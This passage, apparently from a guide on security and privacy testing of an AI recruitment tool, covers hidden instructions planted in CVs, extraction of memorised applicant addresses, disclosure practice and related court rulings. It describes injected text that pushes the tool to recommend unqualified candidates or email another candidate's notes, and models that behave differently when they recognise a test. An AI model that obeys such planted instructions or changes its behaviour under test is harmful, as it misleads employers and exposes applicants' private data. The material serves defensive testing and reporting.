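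New attacks still work on recent models. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark that generates attacks based on real incidents, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security services, so it has an interest in finding such weaknesses.

### Testing the employer's claim

The employer claims in its plan that a hidden instruction raises the share of unqualified candidates recommended for interview by less than 5 percentage points. Suppose the tester first tries 40 published attacks on the exploratory CVs, and the best raises the share by 2 points. The tester then finds a more effective instruction through an adaptive search limited to 200 attempts, fixes its wording, and tests it on 300 CVs that nobody has opened, submitting each version of each CV ten times.

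| | No "yes" with neutral text | At least one "yes" with neutral text |
|---|---|---|
| **No "yes" with the instruction** | 243 | 6 |
| **At least one "yes" with the instruction** | 39 | 12 |

With the instruction, 51 candidates (17%) get at least one recommendation, compared with 18 (6%) with neutral text. The difference is 11 percentage points (95% interval about 7 to 15), so the employer's claim is false. Testing only the published attacks would have suggested that the claim was true.

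The tester should check how the instruction reached the model in the 39 cases where only that version worked. If the instruction was always in text a recruiter could not see, such as white letters on a white page, the employer could set the file converter to remove it. The tester would then need to repeat the adaptive search, because an applicant could put the instruction in visible text instead.

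## Deciding what a result means

In the injection test, a hidden instruction raised the share of unqualified candidates recommended for interview by 11 percentage points. Before the employer can decide what to fix and how urgently, the tester has to rule out other explanations, find the part of the tool at fault and judge how much harm the fault could do.

### Other explanations for a positive result

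Suppose the tester runs the extraction test on 1,000 of the past applications that the employer used for fine-tuning. The tool receives the opening of each one once, and the judge flags 40 outputs as containing the applicant's address. The tool may have memorised all 40, but other causes could produce the same count. It saves work to start with those that the tester can check from the log:

1. **The judge made a mistake.** A person reads the 40 outputs and finds that four have the right street but the wrong house number. That leaves 36.
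2. **The tool copied the address from its input.** The tester searches the whole prompt as the model received it, including the system prompt, earlier messages and file names. Five prompts contained the address in the name of an attached file, which leaves 31.
3. **The tool looked the address up.** The log shows that in 13 cases the tool had retrieved a document or web page containing the address, which leaves 18. Without such a log, the tester can change the house number in the stored copy. If the altered number comes out, the store was the source.
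4. **The supplier updated the model during the run.** Answers to the fixed daily inputs would probably change abruptly. Running probes and controls in random order gives better protection, because an update then affects both. Here the answers stayed the same.
5. **The tool guessed or invented an address that happens to be right.** The tester repeats the procedure, with the same exclusions, on the 999 held-out applications and finds three matches. Guessing therefore accounts for about three of the 18.
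6. **The difference arose by chance.** If both groups had the same underlying rate, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 3 would occur only about 0.15% of the time.
7. **The model behaved differently because it recognised a test.** The tester rewrites the probes to look like a recruiter's normal work and runs the same applications again. If the matches rise from 18 to 30, the original count was too low for ordinary use.

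About 15 of the 40 apparent leaks are therefore cases of memorisation. For a single address, the conformal test makes the same comparison with held-out applications.

A loose success rule makes an invented detail more likely to match a real record by chance. Suppose an invented address has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching any given record. It will almost never match the one application whose opening the tester entered, but if the tester compares it with all 4,000 records, the chance of at least one match is 33%.

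A model that recognises a test can bias the result in either direction. It might refuse a suspicious request that it would normally follow, or follow a strange instruction because the candidate is obviously fictional. Names like "Test Candidate" and identical CVs make the test easier to recognise. If the output mentions a test, that suggests the model recognised it, but a model can also recognise a test without mentioning it.

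Retrieval can also distort a bias test. Changing the name on a CV may cause the document store to return different interview notes, and those notes may change the ranking. The tester can check this by giving the model the same notes for both names. If the difference in ranking disappears, retrieval caused it.

### What a negative result covers

A negative result applies only to the procedure the tester used. If the tool had produced no addresses in the 1,000 attempts, the tester could report a 95% upper limit of 0.3% per attempt for this version of the tool and this way of prompting it. If the true rate were 0.3%, ten independent tries per applicant would still expose about 118 of the 4,000 applicants.

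Allowing more attempts can reverse a test's conclusion. Ahmed and colleagues needed 258 attempts to get past the safeguards on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5,179 on GPT-4.1 in their runs on the first Harry Potter book. A tester who stopped after 5,000 attempts would have reported that GPT-4.1 revealed nothing.

A negative result is also no evidence about routes that nobody tried. OWASP tells testers to list untested routes among their findings and not to assume they are safe. If the tester planted instructions in CVs but not in portfolio pages, the employer needs to know that.

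### Finding the part at fault

A recruiter can't tell the 13 addresses that came from the document store from the 15 or so that came from the model's weights. Retraining the model wouldn't stop the 13 from appearing, and restricting access to the store wouldn't stop the 15. To find the cause, the tester changes one part of the system at a time and repeats the test.

| Part at fault | What points to it | Likely remedy |
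|---|---|---|
| Training data | The fine-tuned model produces the address without the store, and the supplier's original model does not | Remove the record and retrain, with an output filter in the meantime |
| Model | The supplier's original model has the same fault | Change the model, or limit what the tool can do |
| Prompt | The fault disappears when the application sends the CV separately from the recruiter's question | Change how the application assembles the prompt |
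| Retrieval | The search returns an irrelevant or deleted document | Correct the search step or rebuild the index |
| Permissions | The store returns a document to a user who has no right to see it | Check access before the text reaches the model |

OWASP suggests two further checks on the document store. The tester can delete or restrict a document and see whether it also disappears from the search index and any temporary copies. The tester can also forge a document's author or date and see whether the tool gives the document more weight. According to OWASP, many failures in systems like this come from configuration, and sending prompts to the model will not reveal them.

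Some faults need two weaknesses. A hidden instruction to email a candidate's notes to a stranger succeeds only if the model follows it and the tool has permission to send the email. Fixing either weakness would stop this attack, but removing the permission is safer because it works even if somebody finds a more persuasive instruction.

Memorised training data is usually the hardest fault to repair. In a copyright case against OpenAI, a Munich court acknowledged that developers cannot easily remove data from a trained model but still held providers responsible for preventing further infringements. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* lists output restrictions, filters, licences and retraining as possible responses. Of these, only retraining could remove an applicant's address from the weights.

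### How severe the fault is

Severity depends first on how much harm one successful attack would do and how many people it could affect. The tester should then consider how much effort the attack takes, whether anyone can undo the damage and whether an alert would fire in time.

OWASP advises testers to assume that attackers already know which inputs worked. It gives little weight to a system's resistance to reworded attacks, because such resistance mainly deters people who make no effort. An alert can make a risk acceptable, depending on how quickly someone responds and what they can still prevent.

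Existing scoring schemes differ in how they handle intermittent faults. Security teams commonly rate software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), while OWASP lists factors to consider without combining them into a number.

| Scheme | What it weighs | How it handles a fault that occurs only sometimes |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS, version 4.0 | How an attacker reaches the flaw, and the loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability | One setting covers attacks that may need several tries, whatever their success rate |
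| OWASP, prompt injection | Harm, the likelihood that an attacker can deliver the input, and the response to alerts | The tester weighs likelihood, without a formula |
| OWASP, AI agents | How much the agent can do alone, persistence between sessions, spread to other agents, and irreversibility | The tester reports the success rate alongside |
| OWASP, document stores | Whether data crosses an access boundary, how many documents are affected, and what actions could follow | No specific rule |

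CVSS suits the store's permission fault well, because the wrong user either gets the document or doesn't. It suits hidden instructions less well, because an attack that works 2% of the time could receive the same score as one that works 60% of the time. It also has no obvious way to score bias against a group of applicants. Version 4.0 can record how well a system recovers from an attack, but only in a supplementary note that doesn't affect the score.

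For the recruitment tool, the tester should keep the success rate separate from the severity rating, because a single combined number could give a frequent minor problem the same priority as a rare but severe one.

### Two findings with the same success rate

Suppose the tester finds two hidden sentences that each work in 20 of 1,000 CVs. One makes the tool call the applicant "outstanding" in a summary. The other makes it email a different candidate's interview notes to an address the applicant chose.

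| | Flattering summary | Emailed notes |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | A recruiter may read a weak CV more favourably | A stranger may learn about somebody's health |
| Reach | The applicant's own assessment | Any candidate whose notes the tool can open |
| Effort | One sentence in a CV | One sentence in a CV |
| Reversibility | The recruiter can correct the summary | Nobody can recall the email |
| Alert | None | One fires an hour after the email leaves |

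If 50 applicants a year each try one of these sentences once, and their attempts are independent, the employer can expect one success a year and has a 64% chance of at least one. It might tolerate one flattering summary a year while working on a fix, but one leaked health record is a serious breach, so the employer should immediately remove the tool's permission to send email. OWASP likewise warns against dismissing high-impact outcomes just because testers seldom observe them.

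The alert does little to reduce the severity of the second finding. It would help the employer warn the candidate, but only after the notes had been sent. If the tool instead held every outgoing email until a recruiter approved it, the attack would succeed only if the recruiter mistakenly approved the email.

### When a model counts as anonymous

A finding about memorised addresses can also determine whether data-protection law applies to the model itself. The EU's privacy regulators coordinate through the European Data Protection Board, or EDPB. In its Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024) sets two conditions for treating a model trained on personal data as anonymous:

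- The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods, must be insignificant.
- The likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether intentionally or not, must also be insignificant.

Regulators assess each model individually and consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to get the data. The employer's plan to test both the bare model and the normal interface fits this standard. Mondaq's *Unwrapping the EDPB's guidance on AI models and data protection* lists membership inference and inversion attacks among the methods the assessment has to cover, so an extraction test alone is not enough.

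IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* explains that an organisation claiming anonymity must show with evidence that the likelihood of disclosing personal data is insignificant. A tool that gives a past applicant's address in 6.9% of tries would almost certainly fail. Even 1,000 attempts without a leak may not be enough, because the 0.3% upper limit still allows for some disclosures. The EDPB's opinion sets no numerical threshold, so the employer would have to argue that its own figure is low enough.

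If the model fails this test, data-protection law applies to it, so the employer needs a legal basis for using it and has to deal with applicants' requests about their data. Failing doesn't make the model unlawful. The result matters most if the employer wants to give the model to another company. The document store contains personal data whether the model passes or fails.

### Memorised text in court

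Courts have used extraction results to decide whether a model contains a copy of a protected work. In November 2025, the Regional Court of Munich I largely upheld claims against OpenAI by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that ChatGPT reproduced song lyrics largely word for word in response to simple queries. The case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI* explains that the court was convinced that versions 4 and 4o of the model contained the lyrics in reproducible form. The court held that this memorisation was itself a reproduction under copyright law, separate from any copy in the output.

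The ruling is not final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to MME (2026), and the German music site laut.de reported in *KI-Urteil* (2026) that the appeal was still pending on July 31, 2026.

That day, the same court ruled largely in GEMA's favour against Suno, a company whose model generates music. GEMA had given the model only a song's lyrics, style and title, and the model produced recognisable versions of the original melodies. According to Conventus Law, the court ruled out both chance and copying from the prompt, because the prompts contained no melody and the same words would fit many different tunes. Neither side disputed that Suno had trained on all six songs.

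GEMA repeated identical prompts between 4 and 176 times. Suno argued that this provoked the results, but the court held that repetition does not steer a model because the input and the probabilities stay the same. That is correct for each attempt, but more attempts make a coincidental match more likely. A tester would therefore want a control, such as the same number of attempts with lyrics from songs outside the training data.

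The court rejected GEMA's claim that Suno had made the songs available on demand, because users who might need up to 176 tries to get a song could not call it up when they chose. But it held that even one match in 176 tries reached a public, and found that Suno had infringed a broader right. Suno can appeal the ruling.

The type of prompt also matters to a provider's liability. The finding that Suno itself infringed by offering the model relied on open-ended prompts having produced the songs. Conventus Law suggests that a court would have to assess a provider differently if infringing output appeared only in response to prompts that push the model towards a particular result. On that reasoning, text that Gemini 2.5 Pro continued on request would be stronger evidence against a provider than text that GPT-4.1 produced only after 5,179 attempts to get past its safeguards, though both could show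 memorisation.

An English court reached a different conclusion about model weights in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* reports that the judge treated the weights as the product of learned statistical patterns, not as an infringing copy. It cautions against reading the English and German decisions as direct opposites, because the two courts had different evidence.

In two US decisions from 2025, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, judges found that training on copyrighted books can be fair use, with limits. Ahmed and colleagues point out that both judges noted that the authors who sued had not shown substantial extraction of their books. The *Bartz* judge added that the authors would have had "a different case" if users had seen infringing outputs. The decisions therefore give little guidance on a model that does reproduce long passages. The Munich court relied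 on this distinction when it applied US law to Suno's training and rejected fair use.

Text that a chatbot retrieves from the web raises a separate legal issue. In *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher claims that Google trained the Gemini chatbot's models on its articles and reproduced the articles in answers. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advised the EU's Court of Justice to leave the training questions aside, partly because nothing showed that Google had trained on those articles.

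Szpunar proposed two tests for retrieval, summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). One is whether the chatbot obtained the article unlawfully, for example by getting round a paywall. The other is whether the answer only reports the facts or reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. His opinion does not bind the judges, and Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as under deliberation since November 3, 2026. If the judges follow him, a publisher whose article was copied will need to know whether the chatbot retrieved or memorised it. Only a retrieval log or a test with web search switched off is likely to show this.

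## Reporting, disclosing and retesting

The employer, language model supplier or court that acts on a result usually did not watch the test, so it depends on the tester's report to check the result, repeat the test and decide what to repair.

### What a finding has to contain

OWASP asks for reproduction steps and the observed reproduction rate, instead of a pass or a fail, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. Suppose the hidden instruction in the injection test produced a "yes" in 140 of 3,000 applications, or 4.7%. An engineer who tries it once has a 95% chance of seeing nothing and may dismiss the report as a mistake. If the report gives the rate, the engineer can work out that testing 63 CVs once each gives a 95% chance of at least one "yes". The rate also shows whether a repair has helped. If a repair cut the rate from 4.7% to 2%, a pass-or-fail report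 would miss the improvement because it would record a failure both times.

Some companies set a minimum success rate for reported attacks. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty*, which rewards outsiders for reporting safety problems, requires certain prompt injections to work at least 50% of the time. The hidden instruction would fall far short of that, even though 17% of unqualified candidates who apply ten times get at least one recommendation. A high minimum keeps staff from spending time on results they can't reproduce, but it excludes attacks that rarely work on a single try and succeed through repetition.

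As OWASP recommends, the report should also list gaps in coverage as findings, so that someone can act on them. For example, if the test copy had no web access, so nobody could try the portfolio pages, the employer can assign someone to test them, or switch off the links until the pages have been tested. OWASP also advises testers to set the minimum coverage in advance, including how deeply they will test each part and with how many inputs.

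The table sets out the hidden-instruction result as a complete finding and, beside it, lists the faults in this badly worded version: "The AI is vulnerable to prompt injection. A hidden sentence fooled it in 17% of tests. We found no other way in. Severity: critical."

| Item | Complete finding | Fault in the badly worded version |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The employer's claim that a hidden instruction raises the share of unqualified candidates recommended by less than 5 points is false | "Vulnerable" is too vague to test |
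| System | Copy of the recruitment tool, version 4.2, with filters on and temperature at 0.7, tested October 12–16, 2026; the appendix gives the model version and system prompt | "The AI" could be the model or the whole tool, in any version |
| Access level | The assumed attacker is an applicant who learns only whether an interview follows; the tester also saw the logs | Missing |
| Entry point | Uploaded CV, in text that a recruiter cannot see | "Hidden sentence" could refer to a CV, a web page or an interview note |
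| Success rule | The tool answers "yes" at least once in ten applications | "Fooled" has no definition |
| Judge | A program reads the answer field. A person checked all 171 "yes" results and 300 random "no" results and found no errors, so the program misread at most about 1% of the "no" results (95% limit) | Missing |
| Attempts | 300 candidates, each applying ten times with the instruction and ten times with neutral text; the tester chose the wording beforehand, in 200 attempts on other CVs | "17% of tests" sounds like 17% of single attempts, when the rate per attempt was 4.7% |
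| Successes | 51 candidates, or 17% (95% interval 13% to 22%) | No count and no interval |
| Control | 18 candidates, or 6%, with neutral text; the difference is 11 points (7 to 15) | Without the control, the instruction gets the blame for all 17% |
| Severity | Any applicant can try it and no alert fires, but a recruiter can still reject the candidate at interview | "Critical" comes without a reason |
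| Not tested | Portfolio pages, interview notes, CVs in other languages, and attackers who can make more than 200 attempts to find a wording | "No other way in" treats untested routes as safe |

### Withholding probes and personal data

The finding does not include the instruction, because anyone who read it could use it until the employer repaired the tool. The employer needs the exact wording, which can go in a restricted appendix. The tester can put a hash of the wording in the main report, so that anyone who later gets access to the appendix can confirm that it contains the instruction the tester used. A hash is safer here than it would be for a phone number, because someone could recover the number by hashing every possible one, but nobody can try every possible sentence.

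Dziemian and colleagues gave different groups different levels of access to the attacks from their injection competition. They published the testing software but not the full set of attacks, which they offered to run on request. Each participating AI company received the attacks on its own models and on models with downloadable weights, while the UK and US governments' AI institutes received all the attacks. Outside researchers can therefore check the method with other attacks, but must rely on the organisers for results on the full set.

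For recovered personal data, the report should give only record numbers and verdicts. An independent checker can visit the employer, rerun a random sample of the successful queries and confirm the matches without taking any addresses away. Another option is to add invented applicants to the data before the next fine-tuning and publish any of their addresses that the tool reproduces. Such a result would show that the tool can memorise this kind of record, but not that it has memorised real people's records.

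Ahmed and colleagues, who extracted books from commercial chatbots, faced a similar problem with copyrighted text. They published full comparisons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output with the original text of *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, which are both in the public domain. Readers can use these to judge how close a "near-verbatim" match is without receiving a copy of a protected book.

### Coordinated disclosure

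In coordinated disclosure, a tester reports a fault privately and gives the provider time to respond before publishing it. Ahmed and colleagues found in August 2025 that their extraction procedure worked. On September 9 they reported the results to Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI and said they would wait 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the message.

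On November 29, the researchers noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Claude's own interface. They don't say that their report was the reason, and companies regularly retire old models. When the waiting period ended on December 9, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. The researchers then published their findings, arguing that this was responsible given the steps they had taken, and that it would draw attention to the weakness of the safeguards.

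The 90-day wait comes from software security, where a developer can often correct the faulty code and send out an update. If a model has memorised text, its provider can add a filter or withdraw the model within 90 days. But a replacement trained on the same books may have memorised them too, so withdrawing a model is not evidence that its successor is safe.

A fixed disclosure deadline puts pressure on providers and lets authors learn what a model can reproduce, but a method may become public while it still works. Publishing a working method is easier to justify when it extracts a novel anyone can buy than when it extracts job applicants' addresses, which the applicants cannot make private again. The recruitment tool's tester should agree with the employer in advance on who may publish what and when, and should immediately report any leak that affects real people.

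### Where to send a report

Someone who finds a fault by chance may not know whom to tell, unlike a hired tester. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposed standard report forms, rewards and legal protection for researchers, and a Disclosure Coordination Center to pass each report to every affected organisation.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 existing reporting systems run by AI developers, security agencies and incident databases. Three allowed anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. The shortest form, one of OpenAI's, had seven questions, and the longest, from the US research organisation MITRE, had 53.

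Many forms still leave out details that engineers need. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and the user's location, which matters for local laws. Most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box. A name like "Claude" covers several models and modes, available through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products. Only two of the 12 forms have a field for whether the fault is already public or soon will be, although recipients said this was critical for deciding what to handle first.

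The type of fault also affects where a report can go. Longpre and colleagues use "flaw" for any behaviour or condition that allows a breach of a safety or security policy, and "incident" for an event that has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. The recruitment tool can mark down women's CVs without anyone attacking it, so a form that accepts only security vulnerabilities may reject a report of the problem. OpenAI's safety scheme accepts some problems outside conventional security, and OpenAI staff can move reports between that scheme and the company's security bounty.

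FLARE-AI, the open-source system that Longpre and colleagues built, accepts all these types. Reporters answer up to 30 questions, only six of which are required, and the system produces a report that other organisations' software can read. They can download the report or send it to several recipients at once. An early question is about child sexual abuse material. If the reporter answers yes, the system directs them to the authorities and does not accept the material, because even possessing it or submitting it as evidence may be illegal.

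*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes FLARE-AI as a demonstration that, at its launch on July 1, 2026, could deliver reports to only a few organisations. Security researchers testing early versions had used them to report real flaws, but the developers had not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs.

### Faults that several providers share

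A weakness often needs to be reported to more than one company. The competition run by Dziemian and colleagues produced attack strategies that worked on several companies' models, so telling only one company would leave the others' users exposed. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. Zhu and colleagues estimate that notifying a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling out forms.

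Sending a report to everyone is risky because any recipient could leak an unrepaired fault. A central collection of reports would also attract attackers. FLARE-AI reduces this danger by not storing reports centrally, and the reporter chooses who receives them. Recipients also need to publish on the same date. If one company repairs its model and publishes the details after a month, attackers can use them against companies that are still working on a repair.

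### Legal protection for outside testers

An outside tester may break a provider's terms of service or face a lawsuit, even when trying to help. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug bounty schemes, introduced a standard promise to address this. Organisations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not to sue over it, to waive some restrictive terms and to support the researcher if somebody else sues.

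The promise is voluntary and covers only AI systems that the organisation owns or controls. If the employer adopted it, the tester would have permission to probe the recruitment tool, but would also need permission from the supplier of the underlying model.

In the United States, researchers have also asked for protection under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted works. In 2024, officials refused an exemption for research on AI trustworthiness, but according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, they clarified that common research techniques do not violate section 1201. This helps researchers under section 1201 but does not protect them from contract claims. The U.S. Copyright Office (2026) began a new round of exemptions on June 9, 2026, and issued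 its notice of proposed rulemaking on October 28.

None of the ten state AI bills reviewed in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) protects authorised security research that uses an advanced model, and none makes researchers liable for anything. The bills come from seven states, and all of them regulate large AI developers. Four had become law by the time of the review, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut.

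Disclose.io expects the bills to have an indirect effect. Developers that must plan for AI-assisted cyberattacks have another reason to refuse any request that looks like hacking, even from a tester with written permission. The bills concern disasters, typically with more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. No ordinary test would cause harm on that scale. Disclose.io accepts this but argues that developers will restrict any capability that could in theory lead to such a disaster. It presents this as an inference, and notes that AI companies were refusing requests that look like hacking before the bills existed. Connecticut's law comes closest to a solution because it defines a cyberattack as access that is unauthorised or exceeds authorisation, but it doesn't stop a developer from treating an authorised test as misuse.

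### Duties under EU law

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many used in employment. The rule closest to these tests, given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Their instructions must state how accurate they are and by what measure.

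They must also resist outsiders who try to alter their outputs by exploiting a weakness. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data, inputs designed to cause mistakes and attacks on confidentiality. The rule is therefore relevant to the tests with altered certificates, hidden instructions and memorised addresses. It covers bias only in systems that keep learning, whose developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later results. That could matter if the employer retrains the tool on applications the tool has already ranked.

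Article 15 sets no maximum success rate, so a difference of less than 5 points would not by itself prove compliance. Technical standards should eventually provide more detail, and systems that conform to them will be presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared by then, and most of the others were still in development.

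The EU postponed the rules partly because these standards were delayed. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028. The employer therefore has about a year before Article 15 applies to its recruitment tool.

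Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation already requires an organisation to notify its regulator within 72 hours of learning of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the logs show that a stranger has received a real candidate's interview notes, the employer cannot wait for the tester's final report.

### Retesting after a repair

Suppose the employer changes the file converter so that it removes any text a recruiter could not see. The tester needs to find out whether this stops the original instruction, whether another instruction still works and whether the tool still handles ordinary CVs properly. The results might be:

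| Retest | Inputs | Result | Difference, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | The same 300 CVs | 19 candidates recommended with the instruction, 20 with neutral text | −0.3 (−2.3 to 1.6) |
| New instruction | 300 CVs that nobody has opened | 42 recommended with the instruction, 19 with neutral text | 7.7 (3.7 to 11.7) |
| Ordinary use | 400 CVs from qualified applicants, with no instruction | 352 recommended before the repair, 338 after | −3.5 (−6.0 to −1.0) |

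The repair stopped the original instruction from working, but another search of 200 attempts found an instruction that works in visible text. The employer still can't claim that the effect is below 5 points. The tester used new CVs for this part because the employer had seen the old ones and might have adjusted the repair to suit them.

The repair has also made the tool reject more qualified applicants. The tester compares the converted files and finds that the converter now deletes pale grey text, which some applicants use for dates and job titles. The employer could make the converter less strict, which would require repeating all three tests, or have it flag suspicious text for a recruiter instead of deleting it.

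### Checking for recurrence

A repaired fault can return when someone changes the model, the system prompt, a filter, the file converter or the tool's permissions. OWASP advises repeating security tests regularly, and at least before each deployment. It also recommends keeping the attacks that the tester set aside because the employer accepted the risk, since they could matter if the tool is put to a new use. For example, an instruction that only changes a summary may become a serious problem if the employer later lets the tool reject candidates without a recruiter.

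Running thousands of applications after every small update would be slow, so the tester can use a quicker check. Before the repair, the harmless instruction to add the label "K7" worked in 12% of CVs, and the label never appeared with neutral text. If the fault returns at that rate, submitting the instruction in 24 new CVs has a 95% chance of producing at least one label, and a single label is enough reason to run the full test. If no label appears, the fault may still have returned at a lower rate. At 2%, the check would miss it 62% of the time.

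The employer should run this check after every known update and on a schedule, because the supplier may change a hosted model without announcing it. Some probes should stay out of any report sent to the supplier, which may train its next model to resist the probes it receives. After each retraining on new applications, the tester has to repeat the extraction test with a new set of held-out applications, because the tool may have memorised details about people who were not in the earlier data.
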